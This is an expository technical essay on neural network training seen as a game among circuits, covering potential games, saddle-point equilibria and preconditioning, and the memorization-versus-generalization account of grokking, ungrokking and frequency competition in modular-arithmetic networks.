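You don't control the amount subtracted, so your incentives and the 3/4 threshold for hunting stag stay the same. But the payoff-dominant equilibrium is now for both to hunt hare instead of stag. Making the same change to your partner's payoffs gives the two hunters equal payoffs in every cell. The original stag hunt is therefore a potential game, and its potential is highest where both hunt hare.

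Risk dominance depends only on what each player gains by switching, so changing the payoffs in a way that preserves those gains doesn't affect it, though it can affect payoff dominance. A claim that training has left all the circuits worse off than they could have been must therefore specify their payoffs. Whether one resting state has a lower total loss than another is a fact about the network that doesn't depend on how those payoffs are chosen.

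### Competition without conflicting interests

Circuits with a common payoff can still crowd each other out. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both add to the score of the right answer on a training example, so that it exceeds the score of the only wrong answer by $m+g$. The cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-(m+g)})$, and a small increase in $g$ reduces it at the rate

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m+g}}$$

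which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. When both circuits are at zero, this marginal value is 0.5. If the memorizing circuit has already reached $m=4$, it is only 0.018, about one twenty-eighth as much.

Economists call two goods substitutes when having more of one makes extra units of the other less valuable. Any two circuits whose outputs add are substitutes in this sense if the loss is a convex (upward-curving) function of the sum, as it is here. Weight decay pushes the weights of both circuits toward zero however good the predictions become. As one circuit grows, the benefit of maintaining the other can drop below its weight decay penalty, and the other shrinks. Their interests still don't conflict under the common payoff, because the shrinking circuit's payoff rises as the total loss falls. Determining whether one circuit disappears or both survive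 requires a model with two circuits.

A shared part works the other way. Let $s$ be the strength of a layer that both circuits use, so that the output is $s(m+g)$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-s(m+g))^2$. The marginal value of $g$ is now

$$s\,(1-s(m+g))$$

When the circuits' combined strength, $m+g$, is 0.2, raising the shared layer's strength, $s$, from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the marginal value of strengthening either circuit from 0.098 to 0.45. Growth in the memorizing circuit makes it more valuable to strengthen the shared layer, and a stronger shared layer makes it more valuable to strengthen the generalizing circuit. Economists call goods that raise each other's marginal value complements. The shared layer is a complement to each circuit, so one circuit's growth can help the other, as in the strategy coopetition that Singh and colleagues described.

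A stronger shared layer raises the marginal value of $g$ only until the combined output reaches half its target, and lowers it after that. The two circuits can therefore help each other early in training and crowd each other out later, even though the payoff function stays the same. If $s$ stays fixed, they are substitutes throughout.

Both forces appear in a formula from Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, which treats each neuron as a player whose loss is the loss of the whole network. For a network without nonlinear steps and with squared error, the loss from neuron $j$'s point of view is

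$$\ell_j=\sigma_j^2\left(w_j\cdot x_j-\frac{y-o_{-j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

$w_j$ is the neuron's list of incoming weights, $x_j$ is its list of inputs, and $y$ is the target. $o_{-j}$ is the part of the network's output that comes through paths avoiding the neuron, and $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the network's output. The neuron therefore fits whatever the other paths leave unexplained, which makes it a substitute for them. The later weights that produce $\sigma_j$ are its complements. If $\sigma_j$ is zero, the formula no longer applies, and the neuron's output has no effect on the loss.

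### An equilibrium that depends on how the players are drawn

Every local minimum of the loss is a local equilibrium, because no change at all can lower the loss there, let alone a change by one player. The reverse is false. Take

$$L(x,y)=x^2+y^2-3xy$$

with one player controlling $x$ and another controlling $y$. At the origin the loss is zero. If $y$ stays at 0, the loss is $x^2$, so $x=0$ is the best choice, and by the same reasoning $y=0$ is the best reply to $x=0$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium. But if both players move together, so that $x=y=t$, the loss is $t^2+t^2-3t^2=-t^2$, which falls in either direction. The origin is a saddle point, where the surface curves up along each axis and down along the diagonal.

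Now redraw the players. Let one control the sum $p=x+y$ and the other the difference $q=x-y$. The same loss becomes

$$L=-\tfrac14p^2+\tfrac54q^2$$

and the player who controls $p$ can lower it at once by moving away from zero. The origin is no longer an equilibrium, although neither the network nor the loss has changed. A single player controlling both parameters could leave it as well.

Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, compare the strength of the coupling between two players with the curvature of each player's own loss. When players share one loss and the ratio of coupling to curvature is above 1, a point that is best for each player separately is a saddle of that loss. Here the coupling has size 3 and each player's own curvature is 2, so the ratio is 3/2 and the condition holds.

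Gradient flow that starts near such a point almost always moves away from it. If it starts at $x=y=t$, its distance from the origin grows exponentially, however small $t$ is. It converges to the origin only if it starts exactly on the line $x=-y$. An equilibrium between circuits is therefore informative about training only if it is also stable when all the circuits change at once.

This matters more for circuits than for hunters because researchers can often divide the same network into circuits in many ways. Grouping neurons and grouping directions in weight space, as Musat and colleagues do, can produce different lists of equilibria from one training run. The loss has the same local minima under every division that covers all the parameters.

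### What the earlier theorems prove

Researchers first treated neural networks as games about a decade ago, and their theorems concern neurons or layers rather than circuits. Balduzzi studied networks of rectifiers, neurons that output zero when their total input is negative. A rectifier that outputs zero on an example receives no gradient from it, so Balduzzi treats it as a player sitting out the round and calls the result a gated game. In the rounds a neuron plays, the loss is convex in its own weights, though not in all the network's weights together.

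Balduzzi's main theorem is about regret, the gap between a neuron's average loss and the loss it would have had with the best fixed weights in hindsight. If every neuron's regret goes to zero, the distribution of weights visited during training approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no neuron could lower its average loss by keeping one fixed set of weights. For gradient descent with bounded weights and suitably shrinking steps, regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

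A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, but Balduzzi also draws the stronger conclusion that training converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich doubt this. They object that the convergence results Balduzzi cites for potential games cover two players with finitely many actions, and they call the case of more players an open question.

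Their own game adds extra players to make its equilibria correspond exactly to critical points. A "protagonist" at each neuron chooses that neuron's incoming weights. An "antagonist" replaces the loss on each training example with a straight-line lower bound, and "zannis" do the same for each neuron's activation function (the curve that turns its input into its output). When the antagonist and zannis make their best responses, their lines touch the true curves at the network's current state, and each protagonist's payoff is linear in its own weights. A player with unconstrained weights can always improve a linear payoff unless its slope is zero, so the Nash equilibria match the points where the gradient of the true loss is zero.

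The theorem holds in both directions for networks with smooth activation functions. But the equilibria include saddle points as well as minima, and Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that several players acting together could sometimes improve on an equilibrium. Training could stop at any of these equilibria but is likely to stop at only some of them. The game also led to a new training method, regret matching, which adjusts each neuron's weights according to past regrets. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it made fewer test errors than the usual methods, with 32, 26 and 63 percent of the weights in the three layers set to zero.

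A later result appears to contradict this. In *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria*, Djehiche and Tembine (2024) also treat a network as a game, but they prove that for some networks with three or more layers it is not a potential game. The weights in their game are already fixed, and the players are layers, each choosing its output according to its own objective. The equilibria are the states that stay the same when the network's final output is repeatedly fed back in as input. In their example without a potential, three layers pull the signal in turn, each into a different region.

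So the theorem describes a trained network running in a loop, and has no bearing on whether training descends a single loss. Djehiche and Tembine also write training as a game between layers, but they give each layer its own target output, which ordinary training does not supply. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, find a similar split in models of brain activity. If the two neurons in every pair influence each other equally, the activity descends one shared energy function. Otherwise, each neuron has its own energy and the result is a non-cooperative game. As in the theorem, the activity changes while the connections stay fixed.

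### When training has no single loss

Some training really does lack a common loss. In adversarial training, two networks learn against each other, for example one that generates images and one that tries to tell them from real photographs. The smallest example has one player choosing $x$ to minimize $xy$ and another choosing $y$ to minimize $-xy$. Gradient play gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=x$$

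and $x^2+y^2$ never changes, so the two players circle the equilibrium at the origin forever. Adversarial training can also settle in the wrong place. Oliehoek (2019) argues that it gets trapped in local Nash equilibria because gradients allow only small steps, and proposes searching over mixtures of strategies instead, where every local equilibrium is also a full one.

For smooth losses, one test compares how a change in $y$ alters the slope of the first player's loss in $x$ with how a change in $x$ alters the slope of the second player's loss in $y$. If these two rates are equal everywhere for every pair of players, the updates descend a single function. The rates are always equal when the players share one loss, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. In the adversarial example they are 1 and −1, so the test fails. Modules of one network that train on separate losses can fail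 in the same way, but separate losses don't guarantee failure, since the private-cost payoffs differ from circuit to circuit and still pass.

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning to Play Games*, trained two networks on a stream of randomly generated games. One network chose the row of the payoff table and the other chose the column, and each used gradient descent to reduce its own regret against the other's strategy. Their joint play ended close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In games with several equilibria, the networks selected the risk-dominant one in all games with two strategies per player and in 80 percent of those with three. The players here are whole networks, each with its own loss, so the result does not carry over to circuits inside one network.

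Biological learning may mix cooperation and conflict, whereas gradient descent on one loss has no zero-sum part. Fan and Mysore's *Game Theoretic Link Between STDP and Neural Computation* analyzes a rule that changes the connection between neurons according to the timing of their spikes. It treats each neuron that sends input to a common target as a player. The resulting game splits into a cooperative part (a potential game), a conflicting part (a zero-sum game) and a part in which strategy plays no role.

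### Rescaling the gradient

Many optimizers, including the widely used Adam, don't follow the raw gradient but stretch it in some directions and shrink it in others. In continuous time, and ignoring any memory of earlier gradients, this gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-M(\theta)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). Rescaling leaves the resting points where they are, since a zero gradient stays zero. Mahesh and colleagues ask whether it can nevertheless make an equilibrium repel nearby states that it used to attract.

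With a single loss, rescaling the steps by $M^{-1}$ cannot destabilize a strict minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Let $H$ be the matrix of curvatures there. A small displacement $\delta$ from the minimum changes at the rate $-M^{-1}H\delta$. The matrix $M^{-1}H$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $M^{-1/2}HM^{-1/2}$, and by Sylvester's law of inertia these have the same signs as the eigenvalues of $H$. At a strict minimum they are all positive, so every small displacement shrinks, whatever $M$ is. Intuitively, rescaled steps still go downhill, and every direction away from the minimum is uphill.

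When players have different losses, rescaling their gradients can make a stable equilibrium unstable. Mahesh and colleagues built a stag hunt in which two hunters vary their commitment continuously and one has far more at stake than the other. From 81 starting points, ordinary gradient play reached the stag equilibrium 36 times and the hare equilibrium 45 times. They designed a rescaling that made the hare equilibrium unstable, and all 81 runs reached stag. The rescaling had to mix the two hunters' gradients, because adjusting each hunter's own steps separately could not have destabilized hare. Conflict between players is not enough to make this possible, since in a zero-sum game no rescaling can destabilize an equilibrium where each player's own loss curves upward.

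The guarantee for a single loss has limits. Steps that are too large can still move a network out of a strict minimum, as in the example where $x$ kept changing sign. Many minima in neural networks are not strict, because the loss stays constant when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to match. $M$ also has to rescale the whole gradient, including weight decay. The optimizer AdamW applies weight decay separately, which can move the resting points.

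Even when these limits are met, rescaling can change which minimum a network reaches. Adding $x^4+y^4$ to the earlier saddle gives the loss two equally deep minima, at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. Starting from $x=0.1$ and $y=-0.3$, gradient flow goes to the negative minimum. If $y$ moves ten times as fast for the same gradient, it crosses zero before $x$ does, and the flow ends at the positive minimum. The rescaling leaves both minima as stable as before but moves the border between their basins past the starting point.

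## When two circuits have more than one equilibrium

A loss that several circuits share can have one minimum or many. Varma and colleagues built a model of a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that is simple enough to solve by hand. The number of equilibria in the model depends on how steeply a circuit's output rises with the size of its parameters.

### Two strengths and a penalty

In the model, each circuit is a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength, $w_G$ for the generalizing circuit and $w_M$ for the memorizing one. On a training example, both tables give a score of 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other answer. On an unseen example, the generalizing table still picks the right answer, while the memorizing table gives its 1 to a wrong one. The strengths multiply these scores. With 113 possible answers, the right answer to a training example gets a logit of $w_G+w_M$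 and the other 112 get zero, so the total loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+112\,e^{-(w_G+w_M)}\right)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\left(w_G^{1/\kappa}P_G\right)^2+\left(w_M^{1/\kappa}P_M\right)^2\right]$$

The network answers unseen examples correctly only if $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$.

$P_G$ and $P_M$ are the parameter norms that the circuits need at strength 1, so the circuit with the lower value is more efficient. The number $\kappa$ stands for depth. In a plain network with $\kappa$ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength $w$ needs parameters $w^{1/\kappa}$ times as large as a circuit of strength 1.

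The cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the two circuits' strengths, so the best way to divide that total depends only on the penalty, which grows as $w^{2/\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is below 2, each extra unit of strength in a circuit adds more to the penalty than the one before, and the best division uses both circuits. If $\kappa$ is above 2, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the best division puts everything into one circuit, which Varma and colleagues describe as a "rich get richer" effect. Their Theorem D.4 gives the exact division at the minimum of the loss. When $\kappa$ is less than 2, every circuit has some strength there, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. When $\kappa$ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any.

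### Depth 1.2: one destination

When $\kappa=1.2$, $P_G=1$, $P_M=2$ and $\alpha=0.005$, the exponent $2\kappa/(2-\kappa)$ is 3, so the strength $w_G$ is $2^3=8$ times $w_M$. Their values are about 7.8 and 1.0. Both parts of the loss are convex, so this mixture is the only minimum, and gradient descent on the two strengths reaches it from every starting point.

Varma and colleagues used these values to reproduce grokking in a simulation. They made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers, and slowed the generalizing circuit by starting one of its numbers at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorizing circuit. The memorizing circuit grew first. The generalizing circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500 and then displaced most of the memorizing circuit. The loss on unseen examples fell late, as in a real grokking run. Because training had only one equilibrium to reach, this kind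 of grokking is slow convergence, not selection among equilibria.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, reach a similar result with a different network, which sorts inputs into two classes. One feature always reveals the class but is faint, with size $\varepsilon$, and hundreds of others are noise that happens to correlate with the training labels. The network quickly fits most of the training set using the noise, then learns the faint feature over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. They prove that training converges to a single solution, apart from a choice of sign that has no effect on the output. The two-circuit model would also predict a single solution, because the weight on the faint feature is a product of two parameters ($\kappa=2$) and the weight on each noise feature is one parameter ($\kappa=1$).

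### Depth 4: two destinations

If only $\kappa$ changes, from 1.2 to 4, the penalty for strength $w$ becomes $0.0025\sqrt{w}$ for the generalizing circuit and $0.01\sqrt{w}$ for the memorizing one. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the marginal penalty for introducing an absent circuit is infinite. This happens because shrinking a circuit's parameters reduces its output faster than its penalty. With four layers, a circuit whose parameters are a tenth of their full size produces one ten-thousandth of the output but incurs one hundredth of the penalty, which is 100 times as much penalty per unit of output.

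Each circuit alone is now a stable state:

| State | $w_G$ | $w_M$ | Total loss | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizing circuit only | 12.7 | 0 | 0.009 | Right |
| Memorizing circuit only | 0 | 11.2 | 0.035 | Wrong |

In the memorizing state, the remaining cross-entropy is 0.0015. Adding a generalizing circuit of strength 1 would add a penalty of 0.0025, which is more than the cross-entropy it could remove. A circuit of strength 0.01 would add a penalty of 0.00025 and reduce the cross-entropy by about 0.000015. No change in the generalizing circuit alone, large or small, lowers the loss, and the same is true of the memorizing circuit. Both states are therefore Nash equilibria in the full sense, as well as local minima of the shared loss.

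The total loss would fall by almost three quarters if the two circuits changed places, much as two hare hunters would both do better by switching to stag. But if the generalizing circuit gradually replaces the other, the loss rises until the generalizing circuit supplies a seventeenth of the total strength, and only then starts to fall. Small steps without noise do not get that far, but random disturbances might, as *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes. Having no circuit at all is a third local minimum, with a loss of 4.7 and a tiny basin. Deep linear networks have a similar threshold. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that zero is always a local minimum with two hidden layers but not with one.

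When $\kappa=2$, the penalty is a straight line. A unit of memorizing strength then adds four times as much penalty as a unit of generalizing strength, and the only minimum has no memorizing circuit. This model therefore has more than one minimum to select among only when $\kappa$ exceeds 2.

The number of layers in a network doesn't settle whether it has several equilibria, because a circuit can also grow by recruiting more neurons. Doubling the number of identical neurons doubles both the output and the squared parameter norm, which corresponds to $\kappa=2$ at any depth. Layer count alone would suggest that almost every network has several equilibria, since no network has 1.2 layers and one hidden layer already gives $\kappa=2$. The model also assumes that both circuits give identical logits on every training example, which need not be true of real circuits. Experiments are needed to determine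 whether a trained network behaves like the shallow case or the deep one.

When the circuits' efficiencies change, the mixture shifts continuously if $\kappa$ is below 2, and where it ends up doesn't depend on the network's history, but above 2 a network can stay in its old state after the other state has become better. A sharp change in behavior doesn't show that $\kappa$ is above 2, because a single minimum can also move fast. For example, at $\kappa=1.9$, a circuit that needs only 10 percent more parameter norm than its rival gets about one thirty-seventh of its rival's strength.

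### Measuring a circuit by subtraction

Varma and colleagues tested their account on one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. To measure the generalizing circuit, they collected the network's logits for every pair of numbers and every candidate answer, about 1.4 million values. They extracted the part that matches the cosine waves of the circle algorithm, at any of the 56 possible frequencies. They counted the remainder as the memorizing circuit, since nobody understood the memorization algorithm well enough to measure it directly.

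They list several flaws in this method. On training examples, both circuits favor the right answer, so the cosine part can absorb some of the memorizing circuit's output. The measure then overstates generalization and understates memorization. In some runs, the leftover part even counted strongly against the right answer on training examples. They also tracked only the logit of the right answer, although the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the logits of the wrong answers.

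Their efficiency measurements avoid most of this because they come from networks that contain only one of the circuits. Training on random labels produced pure memorizers, since there was no rule to find. Training on large datasets produced nearly pure generalizers, which the team accepted only if the cosine part accounted for more than 95 percent of the logits' size. To produce a fixed logit, the memorizers needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizers needed the same norm at every dataset size.

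This is direct evidence of a changing payoff. More examples raise $P_M$ without changing $P_G$, so the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, with memorizing more efficient below it and generalizing more efficient above it. The measurements varied a good deal between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizers beat some of the generalizers, so the critical size differs from run to run. It also depends on the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider transformers reached near-perfect accuracy with less training data.

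### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines the outcome, removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete addition table, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The team calls this ungrokking and also found it on nine other tasks.

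The theory also predicts that changing the strength of weight decay should not move the critical size, provided there is some weight decay, because the critical size depends on how efficient the circuits are relative to each other. The curves for different strengths almost coincided on modular addition and on most of the other tasks.

Ungrokking is best explained by a change in payoffs, and it counts against the deep case. With $\kappa=4$, the generalizing circuit alone remains a local minimum however efficient memorizing becomes, because the missing circuit still faces an infinite marginal penalty at zero strength. Yet these networks left the generalizing state, even though every step used the whole remaining training set and so had no sampling noise to push them out. A trace of memorization might have survived the first stage of training and then grown, but the simpler explanation is that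 the old equilibrium disappeared or moved.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) draws a different conclusion about weight decay. It reports 356 completed runs of networks with two hidden layers. Nearly all the runs with weight decay of 1.0 or more grokked, but fewer than 60 percent of those at 0.1 did. Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable state when weight decay is below about 1.0 and that stronger weight decay destabilizes it.

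But each run stopped after 150,000 steps, so the ones that did not grok may only have been slow. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to grok at a weight decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1. The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the runs that did grok at 0.1, and it does not follow from the two-circuit model either. With $\kappa=4$, the memorizing state persists until $\alpha$ reaches about 1.47, nearly 300 times the value in the example, so a tenfold increase would not remove it.

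### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the model predicts that one circuit may take over completely or both may remain. If both remain, accuracy on unseen sums should rise late, as in grokking, but stop partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They did not claim that their theory required semi-grokking.

They looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs, with 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 and ten random seeds for each. At least 6 runs clearly showed it at the end of training, and one of their examples settled at 83 percent accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run with 1,532 training examples reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then jumped to 100 percent as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. They suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient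 version of the generalizing circuit.

A lasting mixture would be evidence of coexistence, and therefore of the shallow case, because when $\kappa$ is above 2, any mixture is a saddle point, and even the slightest shift toward one circuit makes a further shift advantageous. But there were only six runs, and the team expected that many of them would have generalized fully with more training. The runs show only that both circuits can share control for a very long time.

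The networks used for ungrokking settled faster, so they provide somewhat better evidence. As the dataset grew, the measured ratio of generalizing to memorizing output rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. A single moving equilibrium would produce that pattern, though the subtraction method used to measure the ratio has flaws.

### Different results from different starts

The best evidence for several equilibria is in an appendix to Varma and colleagues' paper. One semi-grokking network, trained from random weights, reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that first learned the complete table and then continued training on only 800 to 1,000 examples ended at the same accuracy. They conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and how training proceeds affect which circuits a network finds.

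In every run, networks that started from the generalizing solution ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the random starts had not found the best available state. If the loss had only one minimum and both groups had reached it, their losses would have been equal.

This looks like dependence on history, but it has three possible explanations. The randomly initialized networks might have been trapped in a worse minimum. They might have been moving toward the better minimum too slowly to reach it. Training to convergence on small datasets was so hard that the team started from trained networks to avoid it. Or the randomly initialized networks might have built a less efficient generalizing circuit, for example one with a poor set of frequencies, in which case the competition is between generalizing circuits and memorization is not the trap. Training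 both groups further, until their losses either met or stopped changing, would help separate slow training from a trap.

Independent evidence supports the idea that networks can end up with different versions of a generalizing circuit. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that grokked with networks whose training and test performance improved together, on modular addition, handwritten digits and a physics task. Both groups learned the same features, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten.

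Multiple equilibria don't require a depth above 2. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analyzed networks with a single hidden layer, where each hidden neuron climbs a landscape whose peaks are the features it can learn. With plenty of data, the peaks that generalize remain. With too little, memorizing peaks replace them, and in between both kinds may exist. When networks were trained on 20 percent of the addition table modulo 127, two lower learning rates led to the wave features and a higher one led to memorization. The two-circuit model leaves this out because its circuits are fixed tables that can only grow or shrink. Tian also explains ungrokking by a change in the landscape, so in that account too, removing data changes which options are available.

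### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency account is still that grokking can occur without weight decay. If $\alpha$ is zero, the loss in the two-circuit model depends only on the sum $w_G+w_M$. Every division of the same total gives the same loss, so efficiency has no effect and nothing makes the memorizing circuit shrink.

Recent results still conflict on whether grokking requires weight decay. None of the multi-task networks grokked without it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter network on addition modulo 10, and 20 percent of runs grokked without weight decay. With weight decay set to 0.1, 90 percent grokked. At 1.0 none did, because the penalty prevented any learning.

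Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they consider the explanation incomplete, not wrong. In 2023 they speculated that some other effect probably favors the generalizing circuit too, such as the tendency of gradient descent itself to find certain solutions. The speed of grokking would then reflect the sum of this effect and weight decay, which would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but does not always vanish without it.

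Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that many of the failures without weight decay come from rounding. A network that has fitted its training examples keeps scaling up its logits without changing any answers. To turn logits into probabilities, a computer adds their exponentials. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit leads by about 16, the wrong answers' exponentials are too small to change the sum. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, the learning signal from the right answer disappears, and progress stops. In some of their runs, accuracy on unseen sums began to rise but stopped at this point, and higher precision let it rise further.

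The team then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks with two hidden layers grokked without weight decay or any other regularization, on the same 40 percent of the addition table where they had previously stayed at chance. Their parameter norm rose substantially as they generalized. In another experiment, the team removed the part of each gradient that only scales the existing weights. The networks then generalized without the usual delay, and one reached 100 percent accuracy on unseen subtraction problems within 400 steps.

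These results show that weight decay is not necessary. Prieto and colleagues argue that its main roles are to prevent rounding errors and to stop the useless scaling of logits, which leaves a smaller role for efficiency. But the rising norm weakens the efficiency explanation less than it seems to, because efficiency can improve while output and norm both grow. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that, in networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the parameter norm even after training accuracy is perfect. This is close to the extra effect that Varma and colleagues had in mind, and it would give circuits a payoff for efficiency without a weight penalty in the loss.

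Two of the mathematical models suggest a different reason, which doesn't involve efficiency. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, grokking occurs without weight decay when there are slightly fewer noise features than training examples. The noise features then can't fit the labels perfectly, and the remaining error keeps strengthening the faint feature. With more noise features than examples, the network can memorize the labels perfectly and stays at chance. In Tian's analysis, grokking also depends on whether the hidden layer still receives a useful signal. After the output layer has fitted the data, the strength of that signal is proportional to weight decay. Without weight decay, the hidden layer must therefore learn its features earlier, for instance with a high initial learning rate. In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and failed without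 it.

Some evidence against weight decay is weaker than it appears. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on addition and subtraction modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. With 20 percent of the data, these networks generalized without weight decay and with rising norms, while ordinary training failed for 30,000 steps with or without weight decay. But imitation changes the loss, and so the payoff, because the output probabilities contain information that the correct answers alone don't. Nor does the failure of ordinary training prove that 20 percent is too little data, since Varma and colleagues' network that took 18 million epochs to generalize had only 12 percent.

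Other results still favor a role for weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared learning rules that all fitted the training set on addition modulo 31, and measured the weights in directions that had no effect on the training answers. By the end of training, the norm of these weights averaged 5.3 to 8.5 under the rules that grokked and 26 to 135 under those that only memorized. Weight decay normally removes such weights, but a learning signal that is not a true gradient can sustain them. Among runs with the same rule, however, this norm did not predict which would generalize.

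The penalty can also be something other than the sum of squares. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking by penalizing the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalized. Theorem D.4 also covers this penalty, but the threshold for a single surviving circuit is $\kappa=1$ instead of 2. The choice of penalty can therefore change both which circuit counts as efficient and whether an inefficient one keeps any strength.

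## Selection by starting point and speed of learning

Under gradient flow without random noise, a network's starting weights determine where training ends. If the loss has several minima, the network reaches the one whose basin it starts in, even if another is lower. For example, the two-circuit model at depth 4 ends at a higher minimum when the memorizing circuit forms first.

A head start can also decide the outcome when no barrier separates the possible results. Let $m$ and $g$ be the strengths of a memorizing and a generalizing circuit whose outputs add up to fit a target of 1. If each strength is the square of a single weight and the loss is half the squared error, gradient flow gives

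$$\frac{dm}{dt}=c_m\,m\,(1-m-g),\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=c_g\,g\,(1-m-g)$$

where $c_m$ and $c_g$ set how fast each circuit learns. The factor in brackets is the remaining error. It is zero whenever $m+g=1$, so every such division is a resting state, and the starting strengths and speeds determine which one the network reaches. Suppose both circuits start at 0.001 and the memorizing circuit learns twice as fast. It ends at 0.97 and the generalizing circuit at 0.03. The training loss is then zero, so further training does not correct the division, however badly the network does on unseen examples. If the speeds are equal, the ratio of the strengths never changes, and a circuit that starts ten times as strong as its rival also ends ten times as strong.

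With weight decay, however, the established circuit stops growing while a little error remains, just enough to offset the decay. A more efficient circuit can still grow at that level of error, so it eventually takes over, and the starting point affects only how long that takes. In these models, a head start is permanent only if there is no weight decay or if the depth is above 2.

### Twenty-nine frequencies as species

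The two equations above are a special case of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model how populations affect one another's growth. The remaining error corresponds to a food supply that both populations need. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the ecological comparison to networks that learn addition modulo 59. Their network assigns each number a list of 128 adjustable values, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings of the two numbers being added through two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

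The species are the 29 frequencies at which the numbers can be arranged around a circle. A random embedding contains a little of every frequency, but training shrinks all but three to five of them to almost nothing. Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, its total squared size in the embedding. They trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85.

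They then enlarged or shrank a single frequency in the starting embedding. A frequency that started far above the average almost always survived, and one that started far below it rarely did. Initial size therefore causally affects survival.

The early rate of change also mattered. Weight decay shrank every frequency at first, but those that shrank more slowly were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and its early rate of change separated survivors from losers with 83.8 percent accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so a rule that predicts extinction for all of them is right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is good only if the test contained similar numbers of survivors and losers, and the intervention is much stronger evidence.

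The surviving circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency, the network could not do the task. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three. Circles at different frequencies correct each other's near misses, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. The number of survivors rose with the size of the embedding and fell as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed to generalize.

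### A linear equation in place of Lotka-Volterra

Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the changing signals with a general Lotka-Volterra model, in which growth depends on products of pairs of population sizes. It fitted the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had too many free coefficients (464 for each of the 29 frequencies), and the trajectories they computed from it soon went wrong. A simpler equation worked better:

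$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j+b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the effect of frequency $j$ on its growth, and $b_i$ is a constant. The team uses the coefficients $a_{ij}$ to describe pairs of circles as collaborating or competing.

Dropping the products removes much of what made the model ecological. In the usual Lotka-Volterra equations, a species' growth is proportional to its own numbers, so an extinct species stays extinct, but in the linear equation a frequency can grow from zero. More importantly, two Lotka-Volterra species that hinder each other more than they hinder themselves can have two stable outcomes, with the head start deciding which species excludes the other. The linear equation cannot represent that kind of selection, because a linear system with a stable resting state has only one and reaches it from every starting point.

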